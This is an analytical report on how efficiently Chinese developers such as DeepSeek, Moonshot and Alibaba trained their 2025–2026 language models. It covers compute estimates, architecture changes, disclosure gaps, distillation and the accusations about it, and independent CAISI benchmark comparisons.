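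| Average of all 24 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 78.0 |

V4's compute saving over V3.2 is 1.5-fold. This is short of a trend of 3× a year, but how far short depends on the date given to V3.2. DeepSeek (2026) lists V3.2-Exp under 29 September 2025, about seven months before V4. At 3× a year, the compute needed should have fallen 1.9-fold over those months, so the margin (the actual saving divided by the expected one) is 0.8. But most of V3.2's pre-training dates from 2024, and V3 came out on 26 December that year. Measured from then, the expected saving is 4.3-fold and the margin is only 0.35.

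| Date given to V3.2's pre-trained model | Years before V4 | Margin at r = 3 | Margin at r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of V3.2, December 2025 | 0.39 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Release of V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | 0.57 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Release of V3, December 2024 | 1.33 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

These margins treat the two models as equally capable, although V4-Flash scored 1.2 points higher on average. V4-Pro used 3.9 times as much compute as V4-Flash and scored 4.7 points higher. At that rate, a 1.2-point lead corresponds roughly to a factor of 1.4 in compute. Including this factor raises the margin at 3× a year to 1.2 counting from September 2025, and to 0.5 counting from December 2024.

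The 2024 date is fairer for judging how quickly DeepSeek's pre-training methods improved, because V3.2 has V3's network and mostly V3's training. Measured from that date, the improvement over sixteen months was between 1.5× and 2.2×, or about 1.4× to 1.8× a year. The September date is fairer for judging what an observer would have expected from DeepSeek's best model at the time. Measured from September, V4-Flash is slightly ahead of the 3× trend, but only after the correction for its higher scores.

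Both views may underestimate DeepSeek's progress. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on about 2,500 tokens per active parameter, six times as many as it used for V3. Developers train small models on this much text because small models cost less to run, but a larger model could often reach the same score with less training compute. DeepSeek may have used some of its efficiency gains to make V4-Flash smaller rather than to reduce its training compute.

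### What made training more efficient

DeepSeek attributes V4-Flash's lead over V3.2 to better design, data and training methods, but doesn't say how much each contributed. It switched from AdamW to Muon, the optimiser Moonshot used for Kimi K2, for most of the network because the model learned faster and training was more stable. V4 also rescales queries and keys before comparing them, which keeps the attention scores from growing too large, so DeepSeek didn't need QK-Clip, Moonshot's solution to the same problem.

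V4 also has a new way of passing information between layers, called manifold-constrained hyper-connections. Hyper-connections keep several running sums of the layers' outputs (four in V4) instead of the usual one, and mix them at every layer using a small table of weights. This gives the network more ways to combine earlier results while adding little arithmetic. But small errors can build up. If mixing made the numbers 10% larger at each layer, they would grow more than 300-fold over V4-Pro's 61 layers.

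DeepSeek prevents this by requiring the table to have no negative weights and every row and column to add up to 1. The table can then redistribute information among the four sums but can't amplify it. To get such a table, the software rescales the columns, then the rows, and repeats this 20 times. Hyper-connections still add chip-hours that the 6ND rule does not count, though DeepSeek reduced the extra time to 6.7% of a training stage.

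Training was still unstable at times, with sudden jumps in the error. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the choice of experts seemed to make worse. One fix was to choose experts using a slightly older copy of the network's parameters. This made training about 20% slower while it was on, so DeepSeek used it only for a while after each jump. The other fix was to cap the extreme values.

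In post-training, DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, programming and the use of software tools, then combined them through on-policy distillation, which Alibaba had also used for its smaller Qwen3 models. The student writes its own answers, and training reduces the difference between its probabilities for every possible next token and the teachers':

loss = sum over teachers of (teacher's weight × difference between the student's and the teacher's probabilities)

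The student therefore gets corrections for its own mistakes at every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives only one reward for a whole answer. DeepSeek used on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers in place of V3.2's final reinforcement learning stage.

The 6ND figures exclude the compute for these teachers. This omission affects comparisons between finished models, but not the comparison between the pre-trained versions of V4-Flash and V3.2.

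### Cheap to train and cheap to run

Other changes in V4 mainly make it more efficient on long texts. In about half of its layers, V4 merges every four tokens' keys and values into one entry, then uses an indexer like V3.2's to select the most relevant entries. A million-token text becomes 250,000 entries, of which V4-Pro uses 1,024 for each new token. In most of the other layers, V4 merges every 128 tokens into one entry and compares each new token with all the entries, roughly 7,800 for a million-token text. Because merging loses detail, these layers also use the last 128 tokens unmerged.

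For a million-token text, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per new token, although it has more active parameters. V4-Flash needs 10%. V4-Pro's cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them, is a tenth the size of V3.2's.

The new attention also saves computation in training. DeepSeek lengthened V4's training texts from 4,000 tokens to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. With V3's attention, texts of 64,000 tokens would have needed about twice as much computation for attention as for the rest of the network. The 6ND rule gives the same total for either kind of attention, so it leaves out both the computation for attention and the saving.

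DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 10 September 2026. It shows how the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it can move in opposite directions. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 552 billion parameters in its main network and uses 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. Most input tokens go through only the first half of the network, whose output supplies the keys and values that the second half needs.

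The full 16 billion belong in the compute estimate, because during training the model has to predict every token:

V4.1-Flash: 6 × 16 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V4.1-Flash therefore took 1.7 times as much compute to train as V4-Flash, but it can take less to run. In an agent task, the model works through many steps with software tools, and it might read a million new tokens and write 20,000. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, ignoring attention, that task would take 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP with V4.1-Flash, 2.7 × 10¹⁶ with V4-Flash and 1.0 × 10¹⁷ with V4-Pro.

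| | Training compute (FLOP) | Active parameters, reading / writing | Cache size compared with V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 37B / 37B | 100% |
| V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 13B / 13B | 7% |
| V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 49B / 49B | 10% |
| V4.1-Flash | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 8B / 16B | about 2% |

The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model writes. DeepSeek lets users set V4.1-Flash's reasoning effort on a scale up to 100. Settings of 60 to 80 gave most of the maximum setting's accuracy with less than half the tokens.

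V4-Flash costs little per task because it needs only 27% as much arithmetic per token as V4-Pro, excluding attention. In mid-2026, DeepSeek improved it with more fine-tuning, without changing its design. The newsletter article *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the updated model, V4-Flash-0731, overtook V4-Pro on independent tests, at a fraction of the cost of closed models with similar ability. A ranking by pre-training compute would have put V4-Pro well ahead.

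### Three to six months behind

DeepSeek wrote that V4-Pro was slightly worse at reasoning than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimated that it trailed the frontier by about three to six months. Even with such a short lag, V4-Pro could have a large efficiency margin if the leading models used far more compute. At the trend rate of 3× a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. If V4-Pro had matched a frontier model that was three to six months older, it would have beaten the trend only if that model had used more than 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI and Google don't publish how much compute their models used.

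The case that V4-Flash beat the trend is stronger for reasoning tasks. DeepSeek said that V4-Flash, given enough time to think, matched GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, two earlier frontier models. Assuming the same lag of three to six months, V4-Flash beats the trend if those models used more than 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They probably did, since Epoch AI's speculative estimate for the much older o1 is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But some of V4-Flash's reasoning ability comes from using extra computation while it answers, and it did worse than V4-Pro on knowledge tests and the hardest agent tasks.

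### Did V4.1-Flash beat the trend?

V4.1-Flash came out four and a half months after V4, and DeepSeek said its pre-trained version was on par with V4-Pro's. If so, DeepSeek got the same capability with 2.2 times less compute, and the margin is 1.5 if efficiency is assumed to improve 3× a year. However, V4.1-Flash scored lower than V4-Pro on 12 of the 16 text benchmarks they share. It averaged 68.7, compared with 70.9 for V4-Pro and 65.9 for V4-Flash. Judging by the gap between the two V4 models, DeepSeek would have needed about 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 68.7 with its earlier methods. On that estimate, V4.1-Flash used only 1.2 times less compute, and the margin is 0.8.

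DeepSeek also measured how well the models predicted text from its own documents, code and research material, which it had kept out of training. V4.1-Flash did 5–10% better than V4-Pro on every set. This supports the higher margin, but V4.1-Flash's training data included more recent code, which may have resembled the test material more closely.

The parameter counts make V4.1-Flash look smaller and less compute-intensive than it is. DeepSeek says it has a third of V4-Pro's total parameters and a quarter of its active ones. The total leaves out 196 billion parameters in a lookup table called Engram, which stores information about sequences of two to four tokens. Looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic, so Engram adds capacity but little compute. During training, V4.1-Flash has 16 billion active parameters and V4-Pro has 49 billion, so the ratio is about a third, not a quarter.

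After post-training, V4.1-Flash beat V4-Pro on 14 of the 16 benchmarks for which DeepSeek gave comparable scores. DeepSeek says it used no new post-training algorithm and attributes the gains to more and better practice tasks. Several of its AI agents work together to build a programming task, while others attempt the task and check it for errors. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash in millions of simultaneous test environments and distilled more than 40 teacher models into the final model. For the finished model's margin to fall to 1, that work would have had to use about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP more than V4-Pro's post-training. That difference is nearly half of V4.1-Flash's pre-training compute.

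The result against Kimi K3, which Moonshot had announced eight weeks earlier, is more impressive. V4.1-Flash beat K3 on 13 of 16 benchmarks, tied on one, and lost on two tests of science and expert knowledge. Depending on its token count, K3's pre-training took between 9.7 × 10²⁴ and 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 2.2 to 5.2 times as much as V4.1-Flash's. If the two are equally capable, V4.1-Flash's margin is between 1.9 and 4.4, assuming efficiency gains of 3× a year. This is the closest DeepSeek has come to repeating R1's result against a rival whose compute outsiders can estimate.

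DeepSeek chose these benchmarks, though, and most of them test programming and agent tasks, the main focus of its post-training. The scores also depend on the software through which the model works. On the programming benchmark DeepSWE, V4.1-Flash scored between 65.5 and 74.2 across eight set-ups, while DeepSeek listed K3 at 67.5. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* noted that V4.1-Flash rivalled Anthropic's Opus 5 on coding but trailed it on hard reasoning. DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* pointed out that DeepSeek's comparison omitted GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agent tasks in a command-line environment, OpenAI reported 57.9 for Astra, while V4.1-Flash scored 31.2.

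DeepSeek raised that score to 42.3 on 17 October, five weeks after the launch. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, describes the new version as a minor update that changed only the weights. The new version also wrote shorter answers, which made it cheaper to run. If DeepSeek reused the same pre-training, the 6ND figure is still 4.3 × 10²⁴.

DeepSeek had meanwhile begun sending all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash until it could launch a larger model, V4.1-Pro. On 8 November, 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) reported that V4.1-Pro seemed to be in limited testing under V4-Pro's name. A developer had found that the model now solved 32 of 50 private test tasks, up from 24 for the August version of V4-Pro. Most of the gain was in completing the same task three times in a row. The gain could come from new pre-training, which would change the 6ND figure, or from more post-training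 of V4-Pro, which would not.

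## How fully did the developers report their training compute?

DeepSeek published enough about V3 for outsiders to calculate its training compute in two ways. No later release in the table below is known to allow both calculations for all of its training. In the table, "stated" means the developer gave the figure, "derivable" means outsiders can calculate it, and "absent" means the developer's account of the model omits it. A dash means only that no figure has been widely reported.

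| Release | Active parameters | Tokens | Chip-hours | Hardware | Cost | Post-training compute | Use of other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | stated | stated | stated | stated | stated | stated | stated |
| Qwen3, April 2025 | stated | stated | absent | absent | absent | absent | stated |
| MiniMax-M1, June 2025 | stated | stated | derivable for the last stage | stated for the last stage | stated for the last stage | derivable | – |
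| Kimi K2, July 2025 | stated | stated | absent | chip type only | absent | absent | stated |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | stated | stated | derivable in part | – | derivable in part | minimum derivable | – |
| DeepSeek-V4, April 2026 | stated | stated | absent | absent | absent | absent | stated |
| Qwen3.7-Max, 2026 | absent | absent | – | – | – | – | absent |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | stated | absent | – | – | – | – | stated |
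| Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026 | stated | absent | – | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | stated | stated | – | – | – | – | stated |
| MiniMax-M4, December 2026 | stated | – | – | – | – | stated as a share of pre-training | – |

Where the last column shows that a developer described using model outputs, the developer was referring to its own models or, in Moonshot's account of K2, to a language model it did not name.

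DeepSeek disclosed more about R1's training after the release. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a later peer-reviewed account put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at about $294,000. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, that buys 147,000 chip-hours. Even at full BF16 speed, H800 chips could do only 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, less than the 6.1 × 10²³ Epoch AI had estimated for this stage. At 5–20% utilisation, the true figure would be between 0.3 × 10²³ and 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for the reinforcement learning was therefore probably at least six times too high, though correcting it lowers R1's total only from 3.9 × 10²⁴ to about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

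### Less disclosure in 2026

Soon after DeepSeek-V3, few developers reported chip-hours or costs. They kept reporting token counts for longer, but in mid-2026 Moonshot and Alibaba stopped giving them for their largest models, K3 and Qwen3.8-Max respectively, even though they released the weights.

When a developer doesn't report training compute, researchers who need a figure have to use one from elsewhere. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, compares that model's compute with Qwen3.5's by assuming that Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on 36 trillion tokens, the same number as Qwen3. It uses dashed arrows to show that the totals could be much larger, and warns that the training stages it counts differ from model to model.

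Islam and Zaman (2026) measured the trend more systematically in *What Carries Forward?*, scoring the documents for 41 model releases against 24 yes-or-no criteria on pre-training. The criteria come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that grades AI companies on openness. The first three DeepSeek releases in the sample each scored 6 out of 24, V3 scored 5, V3.2 scored 4 and V4-Flash scored 3. Alibaba's score rose in 2025, from 3 for Qwen2.5 to 5 for Qwen3. Across all model families, scores fell in 11 comparisons between successive releases and rose in six.

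These scores partly reflect strict rules. To pass the compute criterion, a developer must give a figure for the final run that covers every stage and explain how it was calculated. None of the 27 open-weight releases passed. Meta reported a pre-training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 but failed because it did not explain the calculation. A release also gets no credit for details in an earlier report unless its own documents say those details still apply, which may have lowered V3.2's score by a point. V4-Flash had new pre-training, so this rule doesn't explain its lower score. The audit includes no models from Moonshot or MiniMax.

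DeepSeek no longer reports how many chip-hours its training took, but it still shares how to train efficiently. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the training software in great detail, down to a change that cut one delay from tens or hundreds of microseconds to less than one microsecond.

### Compared with American developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose less, since they don't publish the training compute of their closed models.

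American open models are a fairer comparison, and their developers' reporting looks similar to that of Chinese developers. In Islam and Zaman's audit, Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 8 and Google's Gemma 3 scored 4, against an average of about 5 for all open-weight releases. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 14 trillion training tokens and 6,144 of Google's own chips for Gemma 3, but no chip-hours. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b it lists 2.1 million H100 hours but no token count, whereas Alibaba and Moonshot gave token counts but no chip-hours for Qwen3 and K2.

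Compute estimates have a lot of room for error when a developer reports GPU-hours without a token count, or the reverse. At the usual 30–50% utilisation, the 2.1 million H100 hours reported for gpt-oss-120b would provide 2.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model has only about 5 billion active parameters, so under the 6ND rule that compute would correspond to 75 to 125 trillion training tokens, compared with the 45 trillion DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash. Most likely, either utilisation was much lower than usual or post-training took up a large part of the hours, but the published figure isn't enough to tell which.

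Dollar costs are an even worse basis for comparison. The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, estimated that Llama 3.1 405B cost $170 million to train, 30 times DeepSeek's figure for V3, but Meta used only 11 times as many chip-hours. The rest of the difference comes from the price per chip-hour, which works out to about $5.50 in the Stanford estimate and $2 in DeepSeek's.

### What the final run leaves out

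Even a complete account of a final training run would omit the experiments, failed runs and data generation that came before it. Companies seldom disclose what they spend on these, but two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models), had to when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

Denain and Wu compared each company's spending on research compute, taken from its stock-market documents, with the estimated cost of the models it released. Because a company pays for a model's development some months before release, they matched each year of spending with the models released in the year starting one quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with models released in 2025. They estimated each model's cost by converting its FLOP into chip-hours and multiplying by a rental price.

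Neither utilisation nor price was known, so they ran the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. They had already made a similar estimate of OpenAI's spending in 2024.

| Company | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
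| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |

MiniMax thus spent $4.40 on research compute for every dollar that went into a final run, Z.ai $8.10 and OpenAI $10.40. If DeepSeek's ratio was in this range, the $5.6 million it reported for V3 would correspond to $25 million to $58 million of research compute.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video-generation model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost $18 million to train, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's. That figure is too low because it leaves Hailuo out of the cost of final runs but keeps Hailuo's experiments in the research total. Z.ai's share may be too high because its research figure covers only computing bought from other companies, and Z.ai also owns some equipment.

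The shares are also of spending, not FLOP. Chips sit idle more during research, when jobs fail or wait for one another, than during a final run that engineers have tuned to keep them busy. A dollar therefore buys fewer operations in research, so final runs must account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

Counting total spending instead of final runs changes an efficiency margin only if the two developers have different overheads. If both spend ten times the cost of a final run, the ratio between them stays the same. A company that follows others might need fewer experiments, since it can read their papers, hire their staff or know that an approach works. Its margin would then be larger on total spending than on final runs. Going by the shares in the table, MiniMax's margin over an OpenAI model would be 2.4 times as large on total spending. Without Hailuo the factor falls to 1.3,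 and it is also 1.3 for Z.ai. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to tell whether followers save on experiments.

### The teacher's compute

Distillation leaves a larger hole in the accounts, because the student's total leaves out the compute that went into its teacher.

DeepSeek's own experiment with R1 shows how lopsided this can be. DeepSeek had R1 write about 800,000 examples, some 4 billion tokens, and used them to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. For the version with 32 billion parameters, the arithmetic is roughly:

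Pre-training of Qwen2.5-32B, at 18 trillion tokens: 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

R1 writing the examples: 2 × 37 billion × 4 billion ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

One pass of training on the examples: 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Distillation added about 0.03% to the student model's training compute. The student then scored 72.6 on AIME 2024, close to R1's 79.8. Its compute total does not include the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train R1.

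So even if a developer reported every operation it carried out, distillation would add little to the total. Forecasters and regulators often want to know how much compute the same model would have taken without a teacher, and they could not work that out from the total.

### How much distillation saves

The Qwen2.5 students suggest very different savings depending on the test. Epoch AI found that they matched other models' scores on GPQA with several times less pre-training compute, and on MATH with hundreds or thousands of times less. A gap that wide is a reason to distrust any single benchmark here. Mathematics problems seem to reward a style of reasoning that a small model can copy, while GPQA also needs scientific knowledge that the model must have room to store. The scores fall accordingly as the students shrink:

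| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| | 14 billion | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| | 7 billion | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| | 1.5 billion | 83.9 | 33.8 |

There is less evidence on the effect of distillation across many subjects. Olmo 3, a fully open American model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats a sixfold reduction in training tokens as the most that distillation could have contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Neither comparison measures training compute directly.

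Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It notes that distilled models tend to be worse at recalling facts and may be tuned to particular benchmarks. It also notes that leading companies can withhold their best models from the public.

A several-fold reduction in compute is large compared with Chinese models' margins. MiniMax-M2's margin over M1 was 2.1, assuming efficiency improves 3× a year. If distillation from Claude had cut the compute needed for M2 by a factor of 3 and had not helped M1, the margin without it would be 0.7. Comparisons between two developers that both learned from American models are more reliable, since much of the benefit cancels out.

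### The accusations

How much Chinese developers have in fact learned from American models is disputed. The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic, which does not sell access to its Claude models in China. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said that it had traced the accounts through network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. A second report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed in September with more companies and much larger numbers:

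| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Z.ai | not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

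The February exchanges mostly concerned programming, the use of software tools and reasoning. DeepSeek's also included requests to grade answers, and such grades can serve as the reward signal for reinforcement learning. Anthropic said it caught MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training the model in question. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within a day.

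Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, suggested about 10,000 tokens per exchange. On that assumption, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained about 130 billion tokens, Moonshot's contained 34 billion and DeepSeek's contained 1.5 billion. DeepSeek's February total is less than the 4 billion tokens it had used to distil R1, while MiniMax's is over 30 times that 4 billion. These totals are still very small compared with pre-training. MiniMax trained M2 on 29.2 trillion tokens, so 130 billion more would have added 0.4% to its compute. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would come to about 1.5 trillion tokens, though Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude for other research.

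The dates limit what these numbers can explain. In February Anthropic did not say when the campaigns took place or which models benefited. In September it named Qwen3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 as models that Alibaba had trained with Claude's help. But Alibaba had released Qwen3.5 in February, before the months in which Anthropic counted the exchanges, so any help for that model must have come from earlier exchanges. The DeepSeek exchanges that Anthropic reported in September also took place too late to help train V4, although they could have helped train V4.1-Flash.

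Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi or DeepSeek. It said Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If this is right, some people who thought they were testing a Chinese model through the company's service were testing Claude. Tests on downloaded weights would not have that problem.

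Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic has not published the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and supports American limits on chip exports to China. In its February post, it argued that rapid Chinese progress should not count as evidence against those limits because the progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but it gave no measurement to support that phrase. In September it added, again without figures, that fewer exchanges than these had brought significant gains in its own experiments.

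Other evidence that developers trained on rival models' outputs is weak. Epoch AI describes attempts to infer from the words a model overuses which other models' outputs it was trained on. These hint that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini, but Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs. In tests by the company Andon Labs, Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude, but it could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

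### The replies

None of the three companies had answered the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them, and Alibaba did not respond when Anthropic first accused it in June. For *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) interviewed a Chinese industry expert, who called distillation a common technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back.

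Fudan University describes a White House memorandum of April 2026 that accused Chinese organisations of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In July, days after the release of Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation at the end of September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

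Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied to Kratsios that Fable had been public for only 15 days when K3 came out. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes this reply alongside AI experts who called the accusation political and reckless. Fifteen days is too short to pre-train a model of K3's size, since even V3 took DeepSeek nearly two months, but it is long enough for some late fine-tuning. Xian also didn't address older Claude models in the reply. According to Anthropic's September report, most of the requests that Moonshot relayed went to Claude Opus rather than Fable.

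China's Ministry of Commerce made the same point about timing in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It also said that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In September, after several American agencies issued a joint warning, the ministry called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. In defending the practice, the ministry did not say whether any particular company had used it. Permitted distillation lowers a student model's compute just as much as forbidden distillation, so for estimating compute, whether a company distilled matters more than whether it was allowed to.

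### What distillation can't explain

Lambert accepts that 100 billion tokens from Claude could noticeably improve a model's post-training. But according to Epoch AI, he argues that distillation can't fully explain how a model learns to reason across many kinds of task. To learn this, a model usually has to attempt tasks itself and learn from its successes and failures, which requires large-scale reinforcement learning and software environments to run it in. Even a developer that distills from a strong model still has to build and pay for these.

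Moonshot and DeepSeek describe building very large numbers of test environments, and MiniMax's reinforcement learning for M4 used the equivalent of a fifth of the model's pre-training compute. Companies would have little reason to do this if they could copy everything they needed from Claude. Alibaba, however, got a better small model from distillation than from reinforcement learning, using a tenth of the chip-hours. It owned the teacher model in that experiment and could train on the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token, whereas a company using Claude from outside gets only the text.

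Distillation could account for a good part of the gains in finished models, especially in programming and tool use, but some of the compute savings have other sources. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B's fourfold saving over Qwen3-14B comes from its mixture-of-experts design.

### Undeclared chips

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300, a recent chip that American rules bar from sale to Chinese companies, and of using more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with this account.

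The 6ND rule estimates training compute from parameters and tokens, so undisclosed chips would not change the result. Suspicions about DeepSeek's chips in January 2025 therefore did not cast doubt on the estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3, provided that DeepSeek reported its token count honestly. Undisclosed chips would matter more for K3. Without a token count, outsiders would have to estimate its compute from chip-hours, and a GB300 does several times as much arithmetic in an hour as the H800 chips that Moonshot used for K2.

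## Do independent tests confirm the apparent efficiency?

Most of the scores used so far came from the developers, who chose which benchmarks to run and which results to publish. Outside testers usually rate the Chinese models lower. A model with a lower rating should be compared with an older or weaker rival, which reduces its apparent efficiency advantage. The size of the reduction depends on how much compute that rival used.

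### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

The most detailed outside tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the US government's standards institute. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on nearly all of them, and led by the most in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also listed cost and security among DeepSeek's weaknesses.

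CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking two months later. The table sets CAISI's scores beside Epoch AI's compute estimates, assuming that CAISI's "gpt-oss" was the 120-billion-parameter version:

| | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | K2 Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | 66 (speculative) | 4.9 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
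| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

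CAISI called K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1, and its average over the eight benchmarks was just four points higher. GPT-5, which was three months older, beat it on seven of the eight. But OpenAI may have used about 16 times as much compute for GPT-5.

The comparison with gpt-oss is more useful because it involves similar amounts of compute. K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on seven benchmarks, and V3.1, released only 16 days after gpt-oss, beat it on six. So an American government tester found that two Chinese models did more with slightly less compute than an American one. Gpt-oss has only about 5 billion active parameters, so OpenAI may have given up some training efficiency to make it cheap to run.

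### V4-Pro and an eight-month lag

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI (2026) combined the results using a method similar to that of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but estimated the difficulty of each task instead of each benchmark. On CAISI's scale, a model with a 400-point lead over another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

| | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4-Pro |
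|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | public | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | private | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | public | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | semi-private | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
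| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | public | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | public | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Combined score | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

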